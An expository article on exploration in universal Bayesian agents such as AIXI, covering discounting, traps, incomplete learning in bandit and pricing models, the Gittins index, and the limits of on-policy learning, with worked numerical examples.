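# Exploration in universal Bayesian agents: dogmatic priors, asymptotic optimality and traps

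## What is a universal Bayesian agent?

A universal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts out knowing almost nothing about its surroundings. It treats every rule that a computer program could express as a possible description of the world, gives each rule some initial probability, updates those probabilities on evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers study it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory around AIXI as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI as the gold standard for a single learning agent because it rules out so few possible worlds.

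The model belongs to general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from reward by trial and error and assumes very little about their environments. Such an agent must choose between collecting the reward it already knows how to get and giving up some of it to find out whether something better exists. It is hard to determine whether a universal Bayesian agent makes this choice well, and stating the question exactly requires some definitions.

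### Actions, percepts and histories

The agent and its environment take turns. At time step t the agent picks an action a_t, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and packets sent over a network, its observations are camera and sensor data, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The theory assumes that only finitely many actions and percepts are possible at each step.

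A *history* is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy*, written π, maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An *environment*, written ν, gives the probability of the next percept (an observation and a reward), given the history and the current action. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept. An agent can learn even though its policy never changes, because a single function can return quite different actions on short histories and on long ones, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

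The setting is general because the environment's response can depend on the whole history. Most reinforcement learning theory works with Markov decision processes, environments whose next response depends only on the latest observation and action. In a small one, an agent can return to the same situation repeatedly and average over what happens. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the chatbot as an example where this fails, since a conversation never returns to the same state. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper has a starker example. The environment shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's latest action is the word "prime" or "composite" and that word correctly describes the number of the current time step. A very short program generates this environment, but an agent can't solve it by counting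 how often each action has earned a reward.

The model also assumes that the agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike notes that this assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game, but often false for a real machine, whose processor is part of the world it acts on. The definitions that follow still make this assumption.

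### Value and the effective horizon

The agent's aim is to collect reward over an endless future, and an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. To avoid this, the theory attaches a weight γ_t to the reward at each step t and requires the weights to have a finite sum. The normaliser Γ_t is the weight still to come from step t onward: γ_t + γ_(t+1) + γ_(t+2) and so on. The *value* of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that leads up to step t, is then

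V^π_ν(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_(t+1) r_(t+1) + … | h ],

where E is the expectation over the futures that π and ν generate together. Values lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do. A value of 1 means full reward at every step from now on. The optimal value, written V∗, is the best that any policy can achieve from the same history.

Without the division by Γ_t, the weighted sum of remaining rewards would go to zero under every policy as the weights shrink, and, as Cohen and colleagues observe, every claim about eventual performance would become trivial. After normalisation, a value of 0.7 means that the agent can expect 70% of what the remaining weights allow, whatever the step.

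The *effective horizon* H_t(ε) measures how far ahead such an agent looks. It is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_(t+k)/Γ_t is at most ε, so anything that happens after those k steps can change the value by at most ε. Geometric discounting, the usual choice, sets γ_t = γ^t for a constant γ below 1, which makes the horizon the same at every step. About 44 steps carry 99% of the weight when γ = 0.9, compared with 459 when γ = 0.99.

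Other weights give a horizon that grows. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, use γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), for which Γ_t is exactly 1/t. The next 99t steps then carry 99% of the remaining weight, so the agent looks 9,900 steps ahead at step 100 and 990,000 steps ahead at step 10,000. They allow such weights partly because people generally become less short-sighted as they get older, and partly because the growth of the horizon determines whether an agent can learn to act optimally at all. In either scheme, the reward at a given step keeps the same weight whenever the agent considers it, so a plan that is best at one step remains best at later steps unless the agent learns something the plan did not provide for.

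### The Bayesian mixture and AIXI

If the agent knew the true environment, which the literature calls μ, only computation would stand between it and the best policy. It does not know μ. It starts instead from a countable class of candidate environments and gives each candidate ν a positive prior weight w(ν). The *Bayesian mixture* ξ is the weighted average of their predictions:

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(percepts | actions).

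After a history h, Bayes' rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight,

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h),

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities of the percepts in h, given the actions in h. Candidates that predicted those percepts better than the mixture did gain weight, and the rest lose it. Take two candidates with equal weight, one of which gave the latest percept a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. A deterministic candidate that gets a single percept wrong drops to zero and never comes back, while a candidate with randomness in it only loses ground. The agent's own choice of action is not evidence about anything here, since every candidate takes the actions as given.

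The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the candidate environments, weighted by the posterior. A *Bayes-optimal* policy maximises this average after every history. The construction assumes only that μ is in the class, which is a good reason to make the class large. The standard large class contains all computable environments, those whose probabilities some program can calculate. Lattimore and Hutter motivate it with the strong Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. Leike adds that the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable. Neither point proves the assumption, but it is far weaker than the assumptions behind most of machine learning.

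AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for this class. Its usual prior favours simple environments by making w(ν) proportional to 2^−K(ν), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment that needs ten more bits of description starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) also defines the agent directly in terms of programs. The agent considers every program that reproduces the history so far, weights each by 2 to the minus its length, and looks ahead by alternating a maximum over its own next action with a weighted sum over the percepts that might follow. Some later work uses the name more loosely. For example, Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses "AIXI" for the optimal policy in a mixture over any countable class,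 with any prior.

Program length depends on the programming language (formally, on a choice of universal Turing machine), and Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI is optimal only on average. As Genewein and colleagues explain, no agent collects more expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the prior, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every one of them. An agent acts in only one environment, so being optimal on average does not guarantee that it will do well there.

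### How a Bayes-optimal agent explores

An agent *exploits* when it takes the action that looks best given what it knows, and *explores* when it takes another action for what it may reveal. Many practical algorithms add exploration as a separate mechanism, for instance by acting at random a small fraction of the time or by adding a novelty bonus to the reward. A Bayes-optimal policy has no separate mechanism and simply maximises expected discounted reward in the mixture. That expectation already includes the value of information, because the agent's later actions will depend on what it has observed.

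A small example shows the mechanism. One button pays 0.5 at every press. A second button, so far untouched, pays either 1 at every press or 0 at every press, and the agent gives the good case a probability of p = 0.2. For the next step alone, the second button looks clearly worse, with an expected reward of 0.2 against 0.5. But one press settles the matter. If the button is good, the agent presses it for ever and its value is 1. If the button is bad, the agent loses one step and goes back to the first button, for a value of 0.5γ under geometric discounting. Trying the second button is therefore worth

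p + (1 − p) · 0.5γ,

which at γ = 0.9 comes to 0.56. Staying put is worth 0.5, so the agent tries the button.

In general, the trial is worthwhile when p exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold falls as the agent becomes more patient, from about 9% at γ = 0.9 to about 1% at γ = 0.99, while an agent that counts only the next reward would need p above 50%. A Bayes-optimal agent experiments only when the expected later gain exceeds the reward it expects to give up now. It places no value on knowledge for its own sake, so if the second button could never yield more than 0.4, the agent would not press it, however uncertain it was about the button. Genewein and colleagues draw the same contrast with novelty bonuses, and add that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment. The Bayes-optimal policy explores whenever exploring is Bayes-optimal, and Leike explicitly rejects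 the view, sometimes held, that it is pure exploitation.

The agent calculates both the expected gain and the expected loss using its own weights. With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, trying the second button is worth only about 0.48, so the agent doesn't press it, even if it would have given a reward of 1.

### The optimality gap and traps

Judging an agent by the real environment calls for a different yardstick. The *optimality gap* after a history h is

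V∗_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h),

the best value attainable in the true environment from h, minus the value of the agent's own policy from h. For the agent that passes up a good button, the gap is 0.5. Cohen and colleagues give a case with chance in it, a choice between two slot machines of which one pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. An agent that keeps choosing the better machine with probability q has a gap of (1 − q)/3, which disappears only as q approaches 1.

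A policy is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if, for every environment in the class, the gap tends to zero along the histories the policy produces there. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives this general form, and the literature distinguishes stronger and weaker versions by how strictly they define "tends to zero". The definition sets no time limit, so an agent can make mistakes for a billion steps and still satisfy it.

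It may also do permanent damage. A *trap* is a part of an environment that the agent cannot leave and where it cannot get high reward. Hutter described the simplest case in the paper that introduced AIXI. There are two possible environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, a first action of 0 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 at every later step, and a first action of 1 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 at every later step. In the other environment, the roles are reversed. The agent cannot tell the two apart before it acts, so no policy does well in both. Tossing a coin for the first action does not help much, because any randomised policy still has a gap of at least 0.5, measured from the start, in one of the two environments.

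Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming ergodicity, roughly that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. The class of all computable environments includes environments where this assumption fails. If the standard compared agents with the best possible play from the first step, no agent could meet it, as Hutter's example shows.

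The actual definition measures the gap from the agent's current situation, which makes the standard attainable in principle. But it also means that an agent in hell counts as optimal, because even the best policy from there earns nothing. From the second step on, its optimality gap is zero, the same as that of an agent in heaven. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this when they first defined asymptotic optimality, and thought it was an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning where mistakes can be permanent. Cohen and colleagues also describe an agent in a trap as "(finally) acting optimally".

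## Why would a rational learner stop experimenting?

The earlier agent passed up a good button because its prior gave the button only a 5% chance of being good. But even a learner whose prior gives every possibility a reasonable weight can run every experiment whose expected benefit outweighs the reward it expects to lose, and still have a positive chance of settling permanently on a worse action. Economists call this *incomplete learning* and discovered it in the 1970s while studying how a shop should set its prices.

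### A seller who does not know the demand

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who does not know how likely customers are to buy at each price. The seller quotes each successive customer one of a finite set of prices, and each sale or refusal gives noisy evidence about demand. The seller updates a prior by Bayes' rule and chooses prices to maximise discounted profit over an infinite horizon. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who chooses repeatedly among slot machines ("arms") with unknown payoffs; here, the arms are the prices.

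*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) frames Rothschild's question as whether the optimal policy will try the best arm infinitely often. Rothschild showed that it need not. With positive probability, the seller never finds out which price is best.

Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, recast the problem with two customers. Each values the product at 1 with probability λ and at a lower amount ν otherwise, and the seller does not know λ. A price of ν always sells, so it reveals nothing about λ. A price of 1 sells only to a customer with the high valuation, so the outcome is informative. If the seller considers every λ between 0 and 1 equally likely, the high price is better for the first sale alone only when ν is below 0.5. Loginova and Taylor's formula puts the cut-off for both sales together at 5/9, so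 for ν between 0.5 and about 0.556 the seller gives up expected revenue on the first customer to learn what to charge the second. Above the cut-off, the seller charges both customers ν and learns nothing about λ.

An endless line of customers would make experiments more valuable and raise the cut-off. But if the low price is still optimal for the first customer, it is optimal for every later one too. A sale at ν doesn't change the seller's beliefs, so the seller faces the same problem with the next customer and makes the same choice.

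### Giving up after two failures

A two-armed bandit shows how a learner can experiment sensibly and still end up with the wrong arm. The safe arm gives a reward of s = 0.3 on every pull. The risky arm is equally likely to be good or bad. A good arm gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls and 0 on the rest, for an average of q = 0.5, and a bad arm always gives 0. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

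One payment proves that the risky arm is good, and the agent then pulls it forever. A failure lowers the agent's belief that the arm is good from p to p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). If q = 1/2 and the belief starts at 1/2, it is 1/(1 + 2^n) after n failures in a row, so it falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9.

When should the agent stop? Further failures only lower the belief, so once a pull is not worth making, no later one will be. It is therefore enough to compare stopping now with pulling once more and stopping if that pull fails. Stopping is permanent, because the safe arm gives no information about the risky one. With values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, one more pull is worth

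(1 − γ)·pq + γ·[pq·q + (1 − pq)·s].

The first term is the expected reward from the pull itself. The bracket covers everything afterwards, which is worth q if the arm pays and s if it does not. Setting the whole expression equal to s, the value of stopping, gives

pq·[(1 − γ) + γ(q − s)] = s(1 − γ),

and so the stopping belief is

p* = s(1 − γ) / (q[(1 − γ) + γ(q − s)]) = 0.03/0.14 ≈ 0.214.

The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the arm is good, and it pulls. After one failure the probability is 0.333, and it pulls again. After two failures the probability is 0.2, just under the threshold, and it stops pulling. A good arm fails twice in a row with probability 1/4, and the agent then abandons it forever, leaving an optimality gap of 0.2 at every later step. The policy is Bayes-optimal for a class of only two environments, but it is not asymptotically optimal in one of them.

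The agent stops after two failures because a third pull is a slightly bad bet. On the 0-to-1 scale, it would reduce expected reward now by 0.020 and add an expected 0.018 later. The prior is hard to blame, since it gives the truth a weight of 1/2 whether the arm is good or bad. The agent's later beliefs are also accurate, because one in five of the runs that begin with two failures involves a good arm, just as the agent believes. The agent also looks beyond the next reward. The first pull has an expected reward of 0.25, less than the safe 0.3, so an agent that counted only the next reward would never have tried the risky arm.

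The policy that quits after two failures has an average value of about 0.351 under the prior. An agent that never gave up on the risky arm would never miss a good one, but would average only 0.25.

### The Gittins index

In the 1970s John Gittins found that an agent with many risky arms can evaluate each one separately instead of planning over its beliefs about all of them at once. Each arm has a number, now called its *Gittins index*, that depends on that arm alone, and the optimal policy always pulls the arm with the highest index. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes this as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index is the guaranteed reward per step that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the arm with the option of switching to the guaranteed reward later. The result requires geometric discounting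 and independent arms, so that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others.

For the risky arm above, the index comes from the same equation as the stopping belief, solved for s instead of p:

G(p) = pq(1 − γ + γq) / (1 − γ + γpq).

| Failures so far | Belief that the arm is good | Expected next reward | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.367 |
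| 2 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.289 |

The index drops below the safe arm's 0.3 after the second failure. *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) splits an index into the expected immediate reward and an upward adjustment for what the agent may learn by choosing the arm. Here the adjustment is 0.173 at the start, 0.200 after one failure and 0.189 after two. The agent therefore still places a high value on learning when it quits, with the adjustment making up almost two-thirds of the arm's index.

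The index can also favour a long shot that a one-step calculation would rank lower. In an example from Scully and Terenin, an agent already holds a prize of 10 and may open either or both of two boxes, paying 1 for each, before keeping the best prize found. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one box, the first would be better, with an expected total of 11 after the payment, against 10.6 for the second. But the first box has an index of 12 and the second an index of 13, and opening the second first is optimal when the agent may go on to open the other.

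Learning can still be incomplete. An arm keeps its index while the agent isn't pulling it, because the agent's beliefs about it don't change. If a run of bad luck pushes the best arm's index below a rival's, and the rival's index never falls that far, the agent never pulls the best arm again. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) proves that discounting also leads to incomplete learning in a general class of such bandits, for which the Gittins index gives the optimal policy.

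### Prices that teach the seller nothing

Rothschild's seller has a fixed list of prices, so each experiment has a minimum cost. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that learning is not guaranteed even when the seller can charge any price and so can experiment with small, cheap changes. In McLennan's model one of two linear demand curves is true, and the seller chooses from a continuous range of prices.

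*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a numerical example in which a seller doesn't know which of two demand curves is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 if the first curve is true and 1.33 if the second is. At a price of exactly 1, the customer buys with probability 0.5 under both curves, so neither a sale nor a refusal helps the seller tell which is true. Such a price is called *uninformative*.

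A seller who maximises expected revenue from the next customer only will raise the price from 0.78 to 1.33 as their belief in the second curve rises from 0 to 1. The price is 1 when the belief is 2/3. A seller with that belief learns nothing from customers' responses, so the belief and the price stay the same. A seller who starts with a different belief may drift towards 2/3 in smaller and smaller steps, because prices near 1 are nearly uninformative. In this example, no single customer can move the belief more than about a sixth of the way to 2/3, so it never crosses that point.

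Suppose the seller initially assigns probability 1/2 to the second curve. From there, the belief must eventually settle at either 0 (certainty that the first curve is true) or 2/3, where the seller charges the uninformative price. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals the current one, so 1/2 must equal 2/3 times the probability of ending at 2/3, which makes that probability 3/4. If the second curve is true, the seller has zero probability of becoming certain of the first, and so ends up at the uninformative price with probability 1. If the first curve is true, this happens half the time. The lasting loss is about 6% of revenue in one case and 8% in the other.

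That seller ignores the future and so never experiments on purpose. McLennan showed that a seller who does value experiments can also end up at the uninformative price. For suitable demand curves, the optimal policy can lead there under every discount factor from zero up to some positive limit.

*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends the result to any finite number of hypotheses, and its mechanism does not need a barrier that beliefs cannot cross. Near a trap, meaning a belief at which the learner would choose an uninformative action, the size of each update is roughly proportional to the distance from the trap. Suppose each observation multiplies that distance by 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability. The expected distance stays the same, but one move of each kind leaves three-quarters of the original distance, so over many moves the distance shrinks toward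 zero. In general, beliefs that start near the trap have a positive chance of converging to it if the expected logarithm of the multiplying factor is negative in every direction, and no chance if it is positive in every direction. The paper also proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the optimal policy changes gradually as the discount factor rises from zero. A trap for a learner who ignores the future is therefore also a trap for one who gives it a small enough positive weight.

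Outside constructed examples, Loertscher and McLennan expect such uninformative actions mostly where each trial has just two outcomes, such as a sale or no sale. With more outcomes, the hypotheses would have to agree on several probabilities at once. They also point to an exception that seems at least as important. If a firm has charged the same price for years, perhaps because the law required it, its experience has already ruled out every hypothesis that made wrong predictions at that price. The remaining hypotheses agree about what happens at that price, so the firm learns almost nothing by charging it again.

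*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) treats the question more generally. Its agent has a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of a random process that it partly controls. Under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. The optimal strategy leads to complete learning in some cases but leaves the parameters unknown in others.

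A rational learner can also stop experimenting before learning everything relevant when there is no noise. Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien studied a seller's learning in 1991, including the case where demand has no randomness. Loginova and Taylor report that even then, guaranteeing that the seller eventually learns everything relevant takes strong conditions, such as a profit function that is continuous and has no separate peaks. Separate peaks are a problem because a small change in price can show the seller which direction raises profit, but not whether there is a higher peak far away.

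### What restores learning

In all these cases, the learner stops experimenting because discounting limits what information is worth and the action that looks best reveals too little about the alternatives. Weakening either factor helps.

Greater patience makes the agent in the two-armed example more persistent. At γ = 0.99, the stopping belief p* falls to about 0.029, and the agent quits after six failures instead of two. Its chance of abandoning a good arm drops from 1/4 to 1/64. At γ = 0.999, it quits after nine failures, and the chance is 1/512. But p* is above zero for every γ below 1, so an agent with geometric discounting always has some chance of abandoning a good arm.

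A horizon that keeps growing does prevent the agent from giving up for good here. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)) described earlier, the same calculation shows that one more pull at step t is better than never pulling again whenever the belief exceeds 3/(t + 5). This threshold falls towards zero, while the belief does not change as long as the agent leaves the arm alone, so the agent must eventually return to it. After two failures, for example, giving up for good is no longer optimal from step 11. The agent keeps returning until the arm yields a reward, which a good arm eventually does with probability one.

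In the pricing problem, a fixed discount factor can be enough to keep the seller experimenting if it is close to 1. Loertscher and McLennan note that a sufficiently patient learner generally avoids nearly uninformative actions. In McLennan's example, the patient seller's price jumps across the uninformative price as the seller's beliefs change.

Another remedy is to force the agent to experiment. Keskin and Zeevi trace this idea to Herbert Robbins, who in 1952 proposed leaving the apparently best arm at scheduled times. If the agent in the two-armed example also pulled the risky arm at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on until it produced a reward, the agent would find a good arm with probability one, and the share of steps it wasted on a bad arm would shrink to zero. Other methods time the experiments adaptively, by valuing uncertain arms optimistically or, as in Thompson sampling, by acting on a hypothesis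 drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

Forced experiments can cost very little. Harrison and colleagues modified their short-sighted seller's policy to avoid the uninformative price. The seller's expected loss, compared with a seller who knows the true demand curve, then stays below a fixed constant however many customers arrive. A seller stuck at the uninformative price loses the same amount on every customer, so its total loss grows without limit. However, Harrison and colleagues count undiscounted revenue over a long but finite run, which favours experiments. Under the discounted objective, extra experiments cannot raise a Bayes-optimal agent's expected value.

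Some kinds of change in the world can also restart learning. Keskin and Zeevi study a *certainty-equivalence* learner, which estimates an unknown parameter from past data and then acts as if the estimate were exactly right. It is not Bayes-optimal, since it ignores the value of information. When the parameter is constant, the learner's estimates have a positive chance of converging to a wrong value at which its actions give it no information. Small fluctuations in its own actions would get it out of this state, but Keskin and Zeevi prove that fluctuations in the parameter may not, even when the parameter's total variation keeps growing. The parameter has to drift away from the uninformative value faster than a critical rate. They also found that the learner can avoid the problem without drift or forced experiments by limiting how much past data it uses and adjusting that limit as it goes.

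## What does a Bayesian mixture learn about actions it never takes?

The seller stuck at the uninformative price predicts sales at that price perfectly but is wrong about demand at other prices, which it has stopped charging. A universal Bayesian agent can end up in the same position in any kind of environment. Its predictions provably become accurate for the actions it takes, but there is no such guarantee for the actions it avoids.

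### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied two observers who start with different beliefs and watch the same endless stream of data. Their theorem also covers a single forecaster, if P is the probability distribution that generates the data and Q is the forecaster's belief. It measures disagreement by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event, given the data so far. The events include claims about the whole infinite future, such as "every raven ever observed will be black". If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, a condition called *absolute continuity*, then the distance tends to zero with probability one under P as the data accumulate.

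Agreement in total variation is demanding. In a simulation from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, two agents watch a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the total variation distance is still 0.23 because they disagree about the coin's exact long-run frequency.

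The theorem does not cover that simulation, because each agent spreads its belief smoothly over all possible biases and so assigns probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65. The agents converge for a different reason. Leike notes that no forecaster can merge in this strong sense with every possible coin. A universal agent avoids this problem because it considers only countably many environments and gives each one positive weight.

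### From the mixture to the agent's own value

Fix a policy π. It generates one distribution over histories with the true environment μ and another with the mixture ξ. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them is w(μ)·μ, so every history h satisfies

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h).

This property is called *dominance*. Multiplying both sides by the policy's action probabilities preserves the inequality, so it also holds for the two distributions over histories. If the true environment has a prior weight of 1/1000, the agent gives every event at least a thousandth of its true probability. The agent never gives probability zero to something that can happen, so Blackwell and Dubins' theorem applies.

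The posterior weights show why the predictions merge. Each weight is a *martingale* under ξ, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. For any candidate ν, averaging over the next percept e gives

Σ_e ξ(e | h) · w(ν | h) · ν(e | h)/ξ(e | h) = w(ν | h) · Σ_e ν(e | h) = w(ν | h).

A martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability one. Here, the convergence holds under ξ. It also holds under μ because ξ dominates μ, so any event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ.

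With probability 1, the true environment's posterior weight does not converge to zero. This weight is its prior weight divided by ξ(h)/μ(h), where ξ(h) and μ(h) are the probabilities that the mixture and the true environment assign to the history h. Under μ, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c, for any c > 1. For example, the posterior weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of the prior weight.

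A formula in QuantEcon's proof links these weights to the accuracy of the forecasts. Written for the agent, it is

distance after h = E_ξ[ |w_∞(μ) − w(μ | h)| | h ] / (2 · w(μ | h)),

where w_∞(μ) is the weight that the truth finally settles at. The numerator is the expected remaining movement in that weight. If ξ and μ still made noticeably different forecasts, future percepts would help to tell them apart and the weight would move. As the weight settles, the numerator goes to zero while the denominator does not, so the distance goes to zero too.

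The step from forecasts to values is short. The normalised discounted sum of rewards lies between 0 and 1, so its expectations under two distributions cannot differ by more than their total variation distance. Therefore

V^π_ξ(h) − V^π_μ(h) → 0

with probability one, along the histories that π produces in μ. This is *on-policy convergence*. Hutter proved in a 2005 book that the difference vanishes in expectation, and Leike strengthened the result to probability one. AIXI's policy is a single function from histories to actions, so the theorem covers it, and AIXI learns what its own behaviour is worth.

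In a deterministic environment, the agent also makes only a limited number of wrong predictions if it always predicts the percept it considers most likely. When it is wrong, it gave the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2. The true environment gave that percept a probability of 1, so its weight in the mixture at least doubles. A weight that starts at 2^−100 can double at most 100 times before it reaches 1, so the agent makes at most 100 wrong predictions.

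### Environments the agent cannot tell apart

The distance can reach zero while the true environment's weight is still small. If that weight stays at 0.1 from then on, the agent's forecasts are perfect even though it assigns 90% probability to other environments.

This happens when the agent's behaviour never separates the truth from its rivals. The posterior odds between two candidates are

w(ν₁ | h)/w(ν₂ | h) = w(ν₁)/w(ν₂) · Π_k ν₁(e_k | h_k, a_k)/ν₂(e_k | h_k, a_k),

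where h_k is the history before step k. The product contains one factor for each action the agent has taken and none for the actions it could have taken. If the two candidates agree about every action taken, each factor is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value for ever. Such candidates are *observationally equivalent* under the agent's policy.

Consider an agent with two levers, a discount factor of 0.9 and three candidate environments:

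- In "plain", the left lever pays 1 on 60% of pulls and the right lever never pays.
- In "jackpot", the left lever also pays on 60% of pulls, but the right lever pays 1 every time.
- In "poor", the left lever pays on 30% of pulls and the right lever never pays.

The prior weights are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, and the true environment is "jackpot". The table shows a run in which the agent pulls only the left lever and exactly 60% of the pulls pay.

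| Left pulls | Weight of "plain" | Weight of "jackpot" | Weight of "poor" | Forecast for left | Forecast for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.087 | 0.128 | 0.562 | 0.087 |
| 50 | 0.900 | 0.100 | under 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.100 |

The agent's forecast for the left lever converges to the true 0.6, and so does its estimate of its own value. Its forecast for the right lever settles at 0.1, although the true figure is 1. The odds between "plain" and "jackpot" stay at 9 to 1 in every row. The forecast for the right lever doubles only because "poor" loses its weight to the other two candidates. If "poor" had predicted a good right lever, the same evidence about the left lever would have lowered the forecast for the right.

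Pulling only the left lever is also Bayes-optimal here. Once the agent has ruled out "poor", trying the right lever once is worth 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.586, while staying with the left is worth 0.6. At the start the values are 0.428 and 0.45, respectively, and trying the right lever is also worse at every belief in between. The agent's optimality gap therefore stays at 0.4 forever, even though all its forecasts about its own future are correct in the limit.

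According to Leike and colleagues, when an agent becomes asymptotically optimal, its posterior generally concentrates on the environments indistinguishable from the true one, not on the true one alone. This is harmless if much the same behaviour is best in all of them, but in the example, the best lever in "plain" is different from the best lever in "jackpot".

A Bayes-optimal agent's lasting mistakes reduce its reward only when it underestimates good options. It avoids those options, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its estimates. If it overestimated an alternative enough to prefer it, it would try the alternative and find out. It can keep overestimating a bad option that still looks worse than its current behaviour, but this does no harm because it never takes that option. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior creates lasting underestimates by giving a large weight to an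 environment that punishes only the actions the agent avoids.

### Self-confirming beliefs in games

Game theorists found the same gap when they asked whether rational players learn to play an equilibrium. For each player, the other players are the environment. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeat a game forever and start with subjective beliefs about each other's strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players use, Bayesian updating eventually makes each player's predictions of future play accurate. Beliefs are compatible if they give the true strategies positive prior weight, known as a *grain of truth*. Players who know their own payoffs and maximise them then come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

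This seems to be more than on-policy learning can achieve, because a best response depends on what the others would do after a deviation. Suppose two shops each earn 10 per period while both charge a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival would earn 15 per period if the rival did not react. If the rival started a permanent price war, the shop would earn 15 in the first period and 2 in each later one. Each shop believes that undercutting has a 90% chance of starting a price war, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it values undercutting at about 4.5 per period and never tries it. If neither shop would in fact react, both are wrong about the response to a price cut, and their actual strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because either shop would earn more by undercutting.

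But they charge the same prices as in a Nash equilibrium between two shops that really would retaliate. The convergence result concerns observed play, which can match an equilibrium even when beliefs about deviations are false. A single agent's optimality gap, however, depends on how its actual environment would respond to the actions it avoids, even if some other environment would have justified its caution.

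Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term *self-confirming equilibrium* for situations like the two shops'. Each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, but they may be wrong about what would happen if a player deviated. The agent with the levers is in a one-player version of this situation.

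Even on-policy predictions fail if the players' beliefs lack a grain of truth. *Impossibility of predicting* (2012) presents very simple games in which players who do not know each other's payoffs almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium. A grain of truth is hard to secure because a rational player's strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so each player's hypotheses must cover opponents who are reasoning about that player. AIXI has the same difficulty with a copy of itself, because the copy is not computable and so lies outside the class of computable environments. Leike constructed a larger class that contains a grain of truth for such agents.

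### What would make the other forecasts accurate

One remedy is to use a class of environments in which the results of the actions the agent takes reveal what its other actions would do. The seller with two possible demand curves is an example, because sales at any price except the uninformative one reveal which curve is true, and therefore the demand at every price. The class of all computable environments lacks this property, because for any environment in the class and any action the agent has not yet taken, the class contains another environment that behaves identically until the agent first takes that action and differently afterwards.

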